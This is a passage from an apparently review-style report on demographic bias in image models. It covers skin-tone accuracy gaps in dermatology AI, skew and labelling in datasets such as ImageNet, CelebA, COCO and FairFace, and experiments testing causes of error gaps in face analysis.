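Results for general-purpose chatbots are also mixed. In *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types*, Housley, Samia and Motaparthi (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o on 324 images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. The model was significantly less accurate at identifying melanoma on skin types III to VI than on types I and II.

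In *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones*, Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang (2026) found no such decline in a later model. They tested it on 460 lesions from Milk10K, a collection with its own skin-tone scale, with 92 lesions from each of five tone classes. The table shows how well GPT-5.2 separated malignant from benign lesions using dermoscopic images alone.

| Tone class | Cancers it called malignant | Benign lesions it called benign |
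|---|---|---|
| 1 (darkest) | 78.9% | 51.9% |
| 2 | 83.3% | 47.7% |
| 3 | 39.6% | 68.2% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 45.5% |
| 5 (lightest) | 47.9% | 63.6% |

Frederickson and colleagues describe performance as broadly consistent because a score combining missed cancers and false alarms did not differ significantly between skin-tone classes. But the model caught about twice as many cancers in the two darkest classes as in the two lightest. The sample was balanced by skin tone but not by diagnosis within each tone, so differences in the kinds of cancer may explain this. Overall accuracy was only 56%, which would limit the model's usefulness even if it performed equally well on all skin tones.

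In *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026), Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues tested ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on all 656 DDI images. Gemini was less accurate on cancers in skin types V and VI than in the lighter groups. The models were scored on naming the confirmed diagnosis, and many of the cancers on dark skin were uncommon, which could explain some or all of this gap. Both models also raised many false alarms. ChatGPT included a cancer among its three suggestions for 57.5% of benign lesions, and Gemini did so for 77.1%. Telling the models the patient's skin type did not significantly improve their accuracy.

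### Disease, sample size and labels

In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effects of disease and skin tone separately by training a simple classifier on embeddings from each of four models. With embeddings from an ImageNet-trained network fine-tuned on images of skin tumours, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each category) fell from 0.62 on familiar diseases to 0.21 on a collection dominated by rashes, infections and other non-cancerous conditions. It fell less with two dermatology foundation models, from 0.52 to 0.36 for DermLIP and from 0.52 to 0.34 for MONET.

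On DDI, each model's scores for its best and worst skin-type groups differed by 0.10 to 0.18. The tumour model did worst on the lightest skin, while DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, did worst on the darkest. Kunwor and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar diseases matter more than skin tone.

The drop on unfamiliar diseases is convincing because the tumour model's embeddings barely grouped images of the same kind of disease together. The comparison with skin tone is weaker. The DDI task had two possible answers and the other task had seven, so a difference of 0.14 does not mean the same thing in both. Each skin-type group also had only 55 to 77 test images. By a rough calculation, a model equally accurate on all three groups would still show a gap of about 0.1 between the best and worst groups by chance, so the test cannot distinguish a moderate skin-tone gap from none.

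Errors in skin-type labels usually make the measured gap in accuracy between groups smaller than the real one. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 80% of light-skinned patients and 60% of dark-skinned patients, in groups of equal size. If annotators mislabel a random fifth of each group as the other, the measured accuracies become 76% and 64%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. Labelling errors can also create a gap. If annotators mistake light skin in dim photographs for dark skin, and dim photographs are harder to diagnose, the model will be less accurate on the group labelled dark even if skin tone has no effect.

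Newer systems may advise on managing a disease as well as diagnosing it. *Validation of a Dermatology-Focused Multimodal Image-and-Data Assistant* reports that one such system, which also asks about the patient's history, diagnosed equally well across skin tones but gave worse management advice for patients with darker skin.

There is little evidence on sex differences. *DermINO* reports consistent accuracy for men and women, but on a different collection from the one used for skin type. Daneshjou and colleagues matched patients by sex but gave no separate results for men and women, and the DDI data that Bhagwat and colleagues used did not record sex. These results do not show whether skin-disease classifiers do worse on dark-skinned women in particular, the group for whom the gender classifiers of 2017 made the most errors.

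## Who appears in curated training datasets, and how they are labelled

Developers train many image models on curated datasets, whose makers choose a source of pictures, discard some and label the rest. Each step can skew the dataset. A group may be rare in it or appear in a narrow range of scenes, or annotators may label the group differently from others. People often conflate these problems, but a dataset can have one without the others.

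In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) examined ImageNet's pictures of people. In the category "first lady", 51.9% of the images show someone with dark skin, but most of the category's images are of Michelle Obama, so a model would learn very little from them about dark-skinned women in general.

### Where the pictures come from

Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test of face matching released in 2007, contains 13,233 pictures of 5,749 people from online news articles. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), which proposes a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets, reports that crowd workers judged the people to be 77.5% male, 83.5% White, 8.5% Black and 8.0% Asian, with only 1.6% aged 20 or under. These figures presumably reflect who was in the news at the time.

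Datasets built from other sources are skewed in other ways. *Diversity in Faces* (2019) compared eight face datasets and found more men than women in six of them. It also found that 36.5% of the faces in IMDB-Face, a collection of film and television celebrities, were aged 20 to 30, compared with 16.2% in the government benchmark IJB-C. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019), in *FairFace*, compared datasets by perceived race, labelling 3,000 random faces from each dataset that lacked race labels. Most were heavily White, especially those built from pictures of celebrities or politicians. Gender was less skewed, with men making up 40% to 60% of most datasets. CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity pictures, has more women than men.

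In the widest comparison of skin tones across datasets, Matias and colleagues ran their Monk-scale classifier on eight datasets, including Labeled Faces in the Wild, CelebA and VGGFace2, a collection used to train face matchers. Tones 6 to 10, the darker half of the scale, were largely missing from almost all of them.

The classifier comes within one tone of the correct answer for about 90% of its own test images, but did so for only 71% of the images in Casual Conversations v2, which it had not trained on. It picked the exact tone for 43% of its own test images and 26% of those in Casual Conversations v2. Errors of this size make the estimated share of any single tone unreliable, but the classifier is very unlikely to have missed a large number of people at tones 8 to 10. The estimates are probably better for CelebA and Labeled Faces in the Wild than for VGGFace2, because the classifier's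 training data included pictures from the first two.

ImageNet's makers collected its images by searching for nouns in several languages on several image search engines. Yang and colleagues point out that search engines favour the most distinctive pictures of a concept. The category "mother" therefore contains mainly women holding children, although mothers are often not holding a child. Searches for occupations also return images with more lopsided gender ratios than the occupations themselves have.

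### Which faces a detector keeps

The makers of a face dataset usually run an automatic detector over their pictures and keep what it finds. Labeled Faces in the Wild used the Viola-Jones detector, which predates modern neural networks, and its creators then deleted by hand any box that did not contain a face. They had no step for recovering faces that the detector missed, so the dataset has few faces in profile and few seen from above or below.

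A face detector that misses one group more often will also make that group rarer in datasets built with it. *Identifying Bias in AI using Simulation* (2018) cites Labeled Faces in the Wild as an example. In *Are Face Detection Models Biased?* (2022), Mittal, Thakral and colleagues tested four newer detectors on web pictures in which people had marked the faces by hand. Accuracy differed greatly by gender and skin tone, although other features of the pictures also affected it. Yang and colleagues asked annotators to find the people for their audit of ImageNet because a face detector might have distorted the count.

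A face detector that misses more dark-skinned faces probably affects their share of a dataset less than the choice of source does. Suppose 10% of the people in a source have dark skin, and the detector finds 85% of their faces and 95% of everyone else's. Dark-skinned people will then make up 9.0% of the dataset. The detector may do more harm by reducing variety, because it is most likely to miss faces that are turned away or badly lit. A model trained on the remaining pictures would have few examples of dark-skinned faces in poor light, which are among the examples it most needs.

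### Which labels are available

ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database of English nouns compiled in the last century. The full ImageNet collection has 2,832 categories of people. Yang and colleagues asked twelve graduate students to flag every category that was offensive or could offend if misapplied. Crowd workers then rated how easily each remaining word brought an image to mind, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy), and the researchers treated words rated below 4 as not visual.

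| Categories of people in ImageNet | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe but not visual | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Safe and visual | 158 | 133,697 |

Some of the 1,593 categories that the students flagged were slurs, but they had instructions to flag anything doubtful, so they also flagged "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist". The ratings for visual categories are also imperfect. "Daughter" scored the maximum of 5, although nothing in a photograph distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman.

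When a label does not describe anything visible, a model tends to learn whatever the search engine returned for it. A network trained on 143 of the safe categories recognised "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, with 89% accuracy, but many of the images in that category showed ancient artefacts and no person.

Most research uses a smaller version of ImageNet with 1,000 categories, only three of which describe people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. A model trained on that version does not learn the offensive categories, though people still appear in the background of pictures in the other categories.

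Yang and colleagues had annotators label 100 images from each of the 139 safe and visual categories that were large enough. The annotators sorted skin colour by eye into light, medium and dark. On average, 6.2% of the labels in a category were for dark skin. The share was far higher for "rapper" (66.4%) and "basketball player" (34.5%), so dark-skinned people were rare overall and concentrated in stereotyped roles. Women were under-represented overall, although some categories were mostly female.

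Age was even more uneven. Only 81 of the 139 categories had enough pictures of adults under 40, aged 40 to 65 and over 65 to be balanced by age, compared with 117 for skin colour and 131 for gender. An earlier audit by Dulhanty and Wong found that males aged 15 to 29 were the largest group in the 1,000-category version. Dulhanty and Wong used models to estimate gender and age, and acknowledged that biased models would miscount people. The same objection applies to *SensitiveLoss* (2020), which estimated gender and ethnicity in popular face databases with classifiers that had scored over 97% on CelebA. CelebA consists of celebrity photos, so a high score on it is weak evidence that a classifier will label other people correctly.

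### How annotators apply a label

Some labels are matters of opinion, such as "Attractive", one of the 40 yes-or-no labels for each picture in CelebA. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, examined whether this label was associated with the same features in women and men. "Women" and "men" here mean the two values of CelebA's "Male" label, which was assigned from appearance. The dataset's documentation gives little information about who assigned it.

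Park and He sorted the other 39 labels into seven bundles by how often they occurred together, and assigned each picture to the bundle it matched best. The table gives the share of pictures labelled attractive in five of the bundles, calculated from the study's regression.

| Bundle of labels | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Young, makeup, jewellery, smiling | 74.7% | 28.4% |
| Pale skin | 77.9% | 49.7% |
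| Brown hair, bangs | 60.4% | 40.4% |
| Wearing a hat | 34.6% | 13.5% |
| Grey hair, facial hair, double chin, necktie | 5.9% | 9.9% |

Between the first bundle and the last, the odds of being labelled attractive in CelebA fell by a factor of 47 for women and 3.6 for men. The steeper fall for women fits the double standard that media scholars have described, in which age and departures from feminine styling count against women more than age counts against men. Someone who only counted flattering labels could miss this and conclude that CelebA favours women, because women were labelled attractive more often than men in every bundle except the last.

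The size of the contrast is very uncertain, because few women match a bundle that includes beards, baldness and the "Male" label itself. Park and He's reported standard error implies that the 5.9% comes from roughly 120 pictures of women, about seven of them labelled attractive. The pattern remained when they left "Male" out of the bundling, but only 255 of the 21,030 pictures in the corresponding bundle showed women. The women and men in a bundle may also have different features from it, so the audit does not show that annotators would have judged a man and a woman with the same features differently.

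A model can learn such patterns and still be accurate. Park and He trained a classifier to predict the "Attractive" label from the other labels, with 79% accuracy. When they trained separate models for each gender, smiling and wearing lipstick generally made the "Attractive" prediction more likely for women and less likely for men.

### Rarity, context and wording in COCO

COCO (Common Objects in Context) is a collection of everyday photographs, each with five human-written captions, that researchers use to train object detectors and captioning systems. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) studied all three kinds of skew in COCO in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*. For each of 28,315 people in the 2014 validation images, three crowd workers judged perceived gender and Fitzpatrick skin type from the picture.

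The workers labelled 61.0% of the people as lighter-skinned (types I to III) and 8.1% as darker-skinned (types IV to VI), a ratio of 7.5 to 1. They labelled 47.4% as male and 23.7% as female. Most of the remaining people were too small or unclear to judge. A darker-skinned woman was the main subject of 226 of the 15,762 images (1.4%).

The annotators were mostly white (77.1%) and male (63.2%), but this seems to have mattered little. On average, skin-type ratings differed by 0.86 of a step between two workers of different races and by 0.87 between two of the same race. However, the researchers accepted only workers who had correctly sorted test pictures into light and dark, which may have excluded people who see skin tone differently. Schumann and colleagues did find systematic differences between annotators from different regions.

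Lighter-skinned people also appeared more with furniture and other indoor objects, and darker-skinned people more with vehicles and outdoor objects. Sinks, potted plants and toothbrushes each appeared with lighter-skinned people more than 13 times as often as with darker-skinned people. Lighter-skinned people appeared in about seven times as many images overall, so these objects were roughly twice as common in images of them.

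On average, the scenes around people differed only slightly by skin-tone group. Zhao and colleagues blanked out the people and trained a network to predict their skin-tone group from what remained. Its AUC was 0.55 ± 0.05, little or no better than chance.

*REVISE* (2020), a tool for finding bias in image datasets, has been used to compare the objects in them. For COCO, it takes gender labels from captions, counting an image as male if a caption mentions a man and none mentions a woman. Zhao and colleagues compared labels of this kind with their own for 5,413 images. The two sets agreed on 66.3% of the images and contradicted each other on 1.4%. The remaining 32.3% could not be reliably given one gender, for instance because the person was too small. Gender counts for the same dataset therefore depend on how the auditor obtained the labels.

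The captions also differed. Their writers mentioned race for 0.54% of people who appeared to be Black and 0.03% of those who appeared to be white, as if white were the default. To separate wording from content, Zhao and colleagues matched each image of a darker-skinned person with a similar-looking scene showing a lighter-skinned person, and kept the 876 images in the closest pairs. Captions for the lighter-skinned group were slightly more positive, averaging 0.073 against 0.059 on a scale from −1 to 1. A classifier given only embeddings of the human captions distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.69, though racial terms left in the captions may explain some of this. When the researchers removed those terms and used only the 100 most common words, the AUC was 0.62.

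### Why a count does not establish a cause

Counting how often a group appears in training data is not enough to explain how well a model performs on it. In COCO, images of lighter-skinned people outnumber those of darker-skinned people by 7.5 to 1. Zhao and colleagues trained six captioning systems on COCO and compared their captions for the two groups. On two measures that reward matching the words of human captions, four of the systems scored only about 2 to 3 points higher for lighter-skinned images. On a third, which checks whether a caption names the right objects and attributes, no system showed a noticeable gap.

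The small gap may also arise because the darker-skinned images are harder to describe, or because people described them in less predictable words, which would lower a score based on matching words even if the system recognised everything in the picture. Only an experiment that changes the training data and nothing else can separate these causes.

Researchers have mainly used Labeled Faces in the Wild for testing rather than training. Because it has too few women and Black people, tests on it can miss a face-matching model's errors on those groups, as tests on IJB-A and Adience did with gender classifiers. The shortage cannot have caused those errors in a model trained on other pictures.

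### Attempts at better data

Kärkkäinen and Joo built the FairFace dataset to balance seven perceived racial groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. They started from a public collection of Flickr photographs and annotated 7,125 randomly sampled faces to estimate each country's racial makeup. They then adjusted how many pictures they took from each country, and stopped sampling the United States and Europe once they had enough White faces.

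The finished FairFace dataset has 108,501 faces. Three crowd workers labelled the race, gender and age group of each face. If all three disagreed, three more workers labelled it, and the researchers discarded the face if those three also disagreed. The researchers then trained a model on the labels and rechecked by hand every face where the model's prediction differed from the workers' label.

The FairFace paper compared a gender classifier trained on FairFace with others trained on older datasets, testing them on pictures from Twitter, news outlets and protests. The FairFace classifier's accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between men and women, and also between White and non-White people. For a classifier trained on a version of Labeled Faces in the Wild, the gap between men and women was 32 points. FairFace differs from the older datasets in its sources and labelling as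 well as its racial balance, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of balance. Dataset size cannot be the whole explanation, because a model trained on only 9,000 FairFace images still did better than one trained on the much larger CelebA.

Balancing FairFace by race did not balance it by skin tone. Matias and colleagues found that even this dataset has few people at tones 6 to 10 on the Monk scale, and they note that its "Latino" group spans the whole scale. Kärkkäinen and Joo, who built FairFace, balanced it by race because skin colour alone cannot distinguish groups such as East Asian and White people. A developer who needs a dataset balanced by both race and skin tone therefore has to label both.

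Yang and colleagues proposed rebalancing ImageNet by deleting pictures of over-represented groups. This needs no new photographs, but it shrinks the dataset, and balancing gender and skin colour together would leave very few images in many categories. Labelling takes a lot of work here too, and crowd workers made 109,545 judgements to label 13,900 images. Yang and colleagues did not publish the labels for individual images because a wrong label could distress the person pictured. As a result, outsiders cannot use the labels to measure a model's error rate for each group.

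None of these projects asked the people in the pictures for permission. Labeled Faces in the Wild also used news photographs without seeking consent, on the grounds that they were already public. Sony AI asked its subjects for consent for the FHIBE benchmark and paid them about $30 for each usable photograph. At that price, a collection the size of CelebA would cost about $6 million before any checking or legal work.

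Developers may test models on FACET and Casual Conversations v2, but the licences forbid training on them. To build a training set that covered the whole Monk scale, Matias and colleagues had to combine seven existing sources. For tones 7 to 10, they relied on CASIA-Face-Africa, the only open collection they found with faces in that range.

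## Experiments on what causes the error gaps

Audits and benchmarks compare groups of people who differ in many ways at once. In an experiment, researchers change one thing and check whether the errors change too. They have altered the photographs shown to a trained model, the data used to train it, and the model's design.

These changes test different possible causes of error. If lightening a woman's skin in a photograph does not change the label a classifier gives her, the classifier is not relying on her skin colour. It may still misclassify her because its training data contained few women with faces like hers.

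### Lightening skin and removing hair

In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap that *Gender Shades* had found. Most of them worked at IBM, one of the companies audited. They rebuilt the audit's set of parliamentary portraits and sorted the people by eye into lighter- and darker-skinned. IBM's updated service gave the correct gender for 82.5% of the darker-skinned women and at least 98.5% of every other group.

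The researchers converted each portrait to a colour space that stores brightness separately from colour, and found that light and dark skin differed almost entirely in brightness. They then changed the brightness in two ways. The first method added a constant to the brightness values. The second reshaped the range of skin brightness to match a lighter or darker face, which was slower but looked more natural.

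IBM's service returns a score from 0 (female) to 1 (male). Lightening the skin in images of darker-skinned women changed the score by no more than 0.1 for 86.6% of the women with the first method and 76.6% with the second. Darkening the skin in images of lighter-skinned women had even less effect.

Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that skin type by itself has a minimal effect, but their figures are consistent with a somewhat larger one. Lightening corrected the labels of five women with the first method and nine with the second, which they describe as very few out of 212. But the service had already labelled most of those 212 correctly. The researchers count only 33 mislabelled darker-skinned women, and nine is 27% of 33. Still, most of the errors remained after lightening, so brightness cannot explain most of the gap.

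Hair length was the next suspect, because 29 of the 33 mislabelled women had short hair.

| Women in the portraits | Correct, short hair | Correct, long hair | Share with short hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned | 75% | 92% | 72% |
| Lighter-skinned | 90% | 99.5% | 46% |

As a rough estimate from these figures, hair length would account for a little under a third of the accuracy gap between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women. If only 46% of the darker-skinned women had had short hair, their accuracy would have been 0.46 × 75 + 0.54 × 92, or about 84%. The same calculation with their actual mix of hair lengths gives 80%, compared with 95% for lighter-skinned women.

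To remove hair, the researchers cropped the portraits to the face and trained new classifiers on embeddings of the cropped images. The gap between lighter- and darker-skinned women remained, at 14 to 20 points depending on the embedding and settings, so hair is not the whole explanation. The researchers also call information about hair unimportant, but the test cannot show this because it used new classifiers, not the one that had done worse on short-haired women.

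The remaining possible cause was the face itself, so the researchers used a technique that searches for the smallest part of an image sufficient to produce the same label. For women it picked out lips, eyes and cheeks, often with visible makeup, and for men the nose and forehead. The researchers suggest that a classifier trained mostly on celebrities of European descent learns facial shapes and makeup styles that are less common among women of African descent. This is plausible, but they applied the technique to correct labels from a simpler classifier, so the results are only indirect evidence about the errors of IBM's service.

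### Synthetic faces that differ in one feature

In 2018, it was too difficult to change the hairstyle in a real photograph convincingly. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* by generating the faces. All the researchers held positions at Amazon Web Services, which had disputed the re-audit of its classifier.

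Their generator is a neural network that turns a list of numbers into a picture of a face. The researchers generated 5,000 random faces, paid people to rate features such as skin tone and hair length, and fitted a linear model that predicts each rating from the numbers. For each feature, the model's weights give a direction in which to move the numbers to change that feature, for example to make the skin darker or the hair longer.

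The directions overlapped at first, so that shortening the hair also made a face look more masculine. The researchers therefore subtracted from each direction the part it shared with the others. For two directions *a* and *b*, each of length 1, the corrected version of *a* is

*a*′ = *a* − (*a* · *b*) *b*

Moving along *a*′ leaves the predicted value of the second feature unchanged.

The researchers made 1,000 sets of eight faces, one for each combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Annotators rated the faces, using the six Fitzpatrick types for skin. After discarding ambiguous, unrealistic and young faces, the researchers tested two gender classifiers, one trained on CelebA and one on FairFace, on the remaining 5,335 pictures.

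Both classifiers did worst on darker-skinned women in real parliamentary portraits, but skin tone made no consistent difference on the synthetic faces. Women were mislabelled more often than men, especially women with shorter hair. Facial hair, makeup, hair length and age had significant effects in a regression that adjusted for remaining differences between the faces, while skin tone had a negligible effect.

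Balakrishnan and colleagues infer that the gap the audit found between skin tones was really an effect of hair length. The estimate from IBM's figures suggests that hair length explains only part of that gap. The two teams also seem to have defined short hair differently, since Balakrishnan's team writes that almost no light-skinned women in the portraits had it, while Muthukumar's counted 46%.

The generator sometimes changed more than one feature at a time. It often added a beard when lengthening a man's hair, which may be why long-haired men were no harder to label. It also tended to add earrings when making a darker-skinned face female. Nobody had rated earrings, so the regression could not adjust for them. The earrings may have made darker-skinned women easier to label and so hidden an effect of skin tone.

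The experiment also cannot detect errors caused by facial features that go along with skin tone in real populations, because it keeps the rest of the face as constant as it can. Muthukumar considered those features the most likely cause of the error gap. Whatever the cause, real darker-skinned women still experience more of the errors.

The audit might lead a developer to add more pictures of dark-skinned women, whereas Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend adding more pictures of short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, and of children. If facial structure and hair both matter, a developer needs both kinds of picture.

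### Race, brightness and hair in face matching

*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan, 2023) extended the method to face matching and varied perceived race instead of skin tone alone. The researchers made six versions of each of 100 starting faces, one male and one female for each of three races (Black, East Asian and white). They then changed the pose, lighting, expression or age to produce 10,200 pictures.

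Synthetic faces don't belong to real people, so there is no record of whether two pictures show the same person. Nine annotators therefore judged each of 48,000 pairs, and a trimmed average of their judgements served as the correct answer.

All three face matchers made the fewest errors on white faces, but the pattern depended on what else had changed between the two pictures:

- When the pose changed, all three had marked racial gaps, and one did much worse on Black women.
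- When the age changed, all three did worst on Black men.
- When the lighting changed, the groups were fairly close, though one matcher did worse on Black and East Asian women.

The researchers also tried removing the hair from the pictures and saw similar trends.

These results are compatible with the negligible effect of skin tone in gender classification, because the task is different and changing a face's perceived race alters its shape as well as its colour. Together, the findings suggest that facial structure matters more than skin tone, but confirming this would take an experiment that varied the two separately on a single task. The annotators may be a weakness, because people are worse at telling apart faces from groups other than their own, and Liang and colleagues could not ensure that the annotators came from different regions. But the annotators' ratings of the pairs did not differ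 between groups.

Brightness may matter more in face matching than in gender classification. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) sorted pairs of real photographs by how bright the facial skin looked. The false match rate was higher when both pictures were very dark or both very bright than when both were in the middle, and it was lower when their brightness differed strongly. Apparently, a matcher is more likely to mistake two strangers for the same person when their photographs are poorly exposed in the same way.

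This complicates NIST's account, which links photo quality to false non-matches and attributes differences in false matches mainly to training data. Pictures of African Americans were darker on average, though the range of brightness overlapped widely between groups, so exposure could contribute to the racial gap in false matches. The study sorted existing photographs instead of altering them, and very dark pictures may have other faults. But its proposed remedy, adjusting the lighting until each face reaches a target brightness, would be easy to test at a border gate or police station.

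*Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues, 2020) investigated why face recognition is less accurate for women. Pictures of two different women tend to score as more alike than pictures of two different men, and two pictures of the same woman tend to score as less alike than two of the same man. Any threshold therefore has more trouble separating same-person pairs from different-person pairs for women. The researchers kept only pictures with neutral expressions, then only those with the head held level, then only those with no hair or hat over the forehead, and the gap persisted each time.

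Hair may still matter in other ways, such as by covering the cheeks or changing between photographs. *Is Face Recognition Sexist?* (2020) attributes the gender gap to "gendered hairstyles and biology" in its subtitle, and Sony AI linked women's failed matches to varied hairstyles in its tests on FHIBE.

### Retraining on equal numbers

The most common explanation for the gaps is that training datasets contain too few women and too few non-white people. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) states that if this explanation is correct, training on equal numbers of men and women should remove or greatly reduce the gender gap.

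Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, tested that prediction by training a face matcher 42 times. They used two datasets, seven mixes of men and women, and three loss functions (formulas that measure a network's errors during training). Five of the mixes had the same number of people and pictures and differed only in the share of women.

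The table shows those five mixes for the most accurate combination of dataset and loss function. Each figure is the percentage of genuine pairs that the matcher accepted at a false match rate of 0.001%. MORPH consists of controlled portraits, and IJB-B of celebrity pictures and video stills from the web.

| Women's share of training data | MORPH, white: men / women | MORPH, African American: men / women | IJB-B: men / women |
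|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.9 / 97.7 | 94.8 / 98.4 | 35.4 / 19.4 |
| 75% | 98.6 / 97.6 | 99.4 / 98.9 | 38.2 / 24.2 |
| 50% | 99.2 / 97.5 | 99.7 / 98.4 | 51.7 / 27.2 |
| 25% | 99.2 / 96.5 | 99.8 / 98.6 | 43.4 / 23.0 |
| 0% | 99.5 / 94.9 | 99.8 / 97.9 | 38.8 / 20.4 |

Equal numbers did not produce equal accuracy. In a related test, the researchers made each full dataset balanced by deleting men, and the matchers trained on the result were more accurate for men in 22 of 24 comparisons. For the combination in the table, the gap was smallest when women made up 75% of the training data. (The paper's abstract says that a majority of male images minimises the gap, but the results for this combination show the reverse.)

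Raising women's share of the training data from 50% to 75% narrowed the gap, but it lowered accuracy on IJB-B by 13.5 points for men and 2.9 points for women. A developer who looked only at the gap would have chosen a matcher that was less accurate for both. Removing images of men to balance the full dataset also lowered women's accuracy on IJB-B, from 25.7% to 22.3%, presumably because what the matcher learns from men's faces also helps it match women's.

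Each mix was trained only once per combination, so differences of less than a point may be due to chance. The all-female set also contained more people under 30 than the all-male one. Neither problem easily explains the advantage for men in 22 of 24 comparisons.

Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) ran similar experiments on race in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*. They used a dataset with 7,000 people in each of four groups, labeled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. They first trained matchers on one group at a time. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that one type of matcher judged correctly, averaged over five runs.

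| Trained only on | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 85.5 | 75.0 | 82.4 | 80.9 |
| Asian | 58.6 | 71.8 | 68.7 | 66.5 |
| Caucasian | 71.5 | 76.4 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Indian | 61.2 | 68.5 | 73.7 | 75.8 |

The matcher trained on Asian faces was less accurate on Asian faces than the matchers trained on African or Caucasian faces. One possible reason is that Asian and Indian faces filled more of the frame in the training pictures than in the test pictures. A dataset can have equal numbers of people from each group even if its pictures of some groups are less useful for training.

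Gwilliam and colleagues then trained matchers on 89 mixes of the four groups, keeping the number of people and pictures the same. They measured fairness by the variance of the four accuracies, which is zero when accuracy is the same for every group.

| Training mix | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of each group | 71.7 | 71.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 13.53 |
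| 30% African, 23.3% of each other group | 73.0 | 71.8 | 79.3 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 8.24 |

The paper presents this as evidence that a slightly skewed dataset can be fairer than a balanced one, but its other results seem to weaken that comparison. Of the 22 mixes closest to the balanced one, 21 had a lower variance, including one with 30% *Caucasian* faces (11.40). Since almost any small change seems to help, the most likely explanation is that the balanced run's variance was unusually high by chance.

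Larger shifts give a more believable pattern. The variance was 9.40 with 40% African faces and 16.51 with 40% Caucasian faces, so extra African faces probably help. The firmer finding is that a nine-point gap between Caucasian and African faces remained with equal numbers.

In a final experiment, the researchers added either new pictures of people already in a dataset or the same number of pictures of new people. In nearly every comparison, new pictures of the same people raised accuracy more. Variety within each person's pictures seems to matter as well as the number of people, although most dataset counts record only the number of people.

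### Predictions more skewed than the data

Bias amplification means that a model's predictions are more skewed between groups than the data it was trained on. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, a different team from the one that audited COCO's captions, measured it in models that name the activity or objects in a picture together with the perceived gender of the person. For an activity such as cooking, they defined the bias towards women as

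*b*(cooking, woman) = *c*(cooking, woman) / (*c*(cooking, woman) + *c*(cooking, man))

where *c* counts the pictures with that pair of labels. In the training set of imSitu, a collection of pictures labelled with activities, men did 33% of the cooking, so the bias towards women was 0.67. On new pictures, the trained model named a man as the cook only 16% of the time, which raised the bias to 0.84. The amplification was 0.17, or 17 percentage points.

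Optimizing a model for accuracy can be enough to produce this result. Suppose the model can tell the cook's gender in half the pictures and guesses "woman" in the rest, because that is right two times in three. It will then label 16 or 17 of every 100 cooks as men. This explanation is hypothetical, but it closely matches the real figure.

Amplification averaged 5.0 points for activities in imSitu and 3.6 points for objects in COCO. It was larger where the training data was more skewed, at 7.2 and 8.1 points for labels with at least a 70:30 split. But only 46% of activities and 66% of objects showed any amplification.

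Zhao and colleagues also tried to correct the predictions by adjusting the labels for a whole set of pictures at once, aiming to keep each activity's gender ratio within five points of its ratio in the training data. This cut average amplification on imSitu's test pictures from 4.2 to 2.5 points with almost no loss of accuracy. For cooking, men's share rose only from 16% to 20%. Even a perfect correction would only bring that share back to 33%, because the method uses the training data as its target.

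These models had to output a gender. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) asked whether models that name only objects or activities also pick up gender, and whether balancing the data prevents this. They trained a second network to guess the gender of the person in the image from the first model's output. If the output carries no information about gender, the second network will be right 50% of the time.

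Correct labels also reveal gender to some extent, since some objects appear more often with women. For a fair comparison, the researchers added random errors to the correct labels until the labels were as inaccurate as the model's predictions, and had a network guess gender from them. Amplification is the network's success rate with the model's predictions minus its success rate with the altered labels.

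| Training data | Gender guessed from labels with random errors | Gender guessed from model's output | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 points |
| COCO, balanced | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |
| imSitu, original | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 points |
| imSitu, balanced | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 points |

In the balanced versions, every label occurred about equally often with men and women. The models' outputs still revealed a good deal about a person's gender, even though the labels revealed almost nothing about it.

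Wang and colleagues attribute this to unlabelled features. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women cooking, and children appear in many of the cooking pictures. A model may learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear more often with women across the whole dataset, the model will predict cooking more often for women. COCO has labels for only 80 kinds of object, so no one can balance everything else in its pictures. The surroundings do seem to contribute, since amplification fell but was still 5.3 points when the researchers covered every person in COCO with a black box.

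The comparison may exaggerate the effect somewhat. The network that predicted from the model's output received graded scores, while the one that predicted from labels received only yes-or-no values, which carry less information. Balancing also cut the COCO training set from 22,826 pictures to 6,156 and made the model less accurate.

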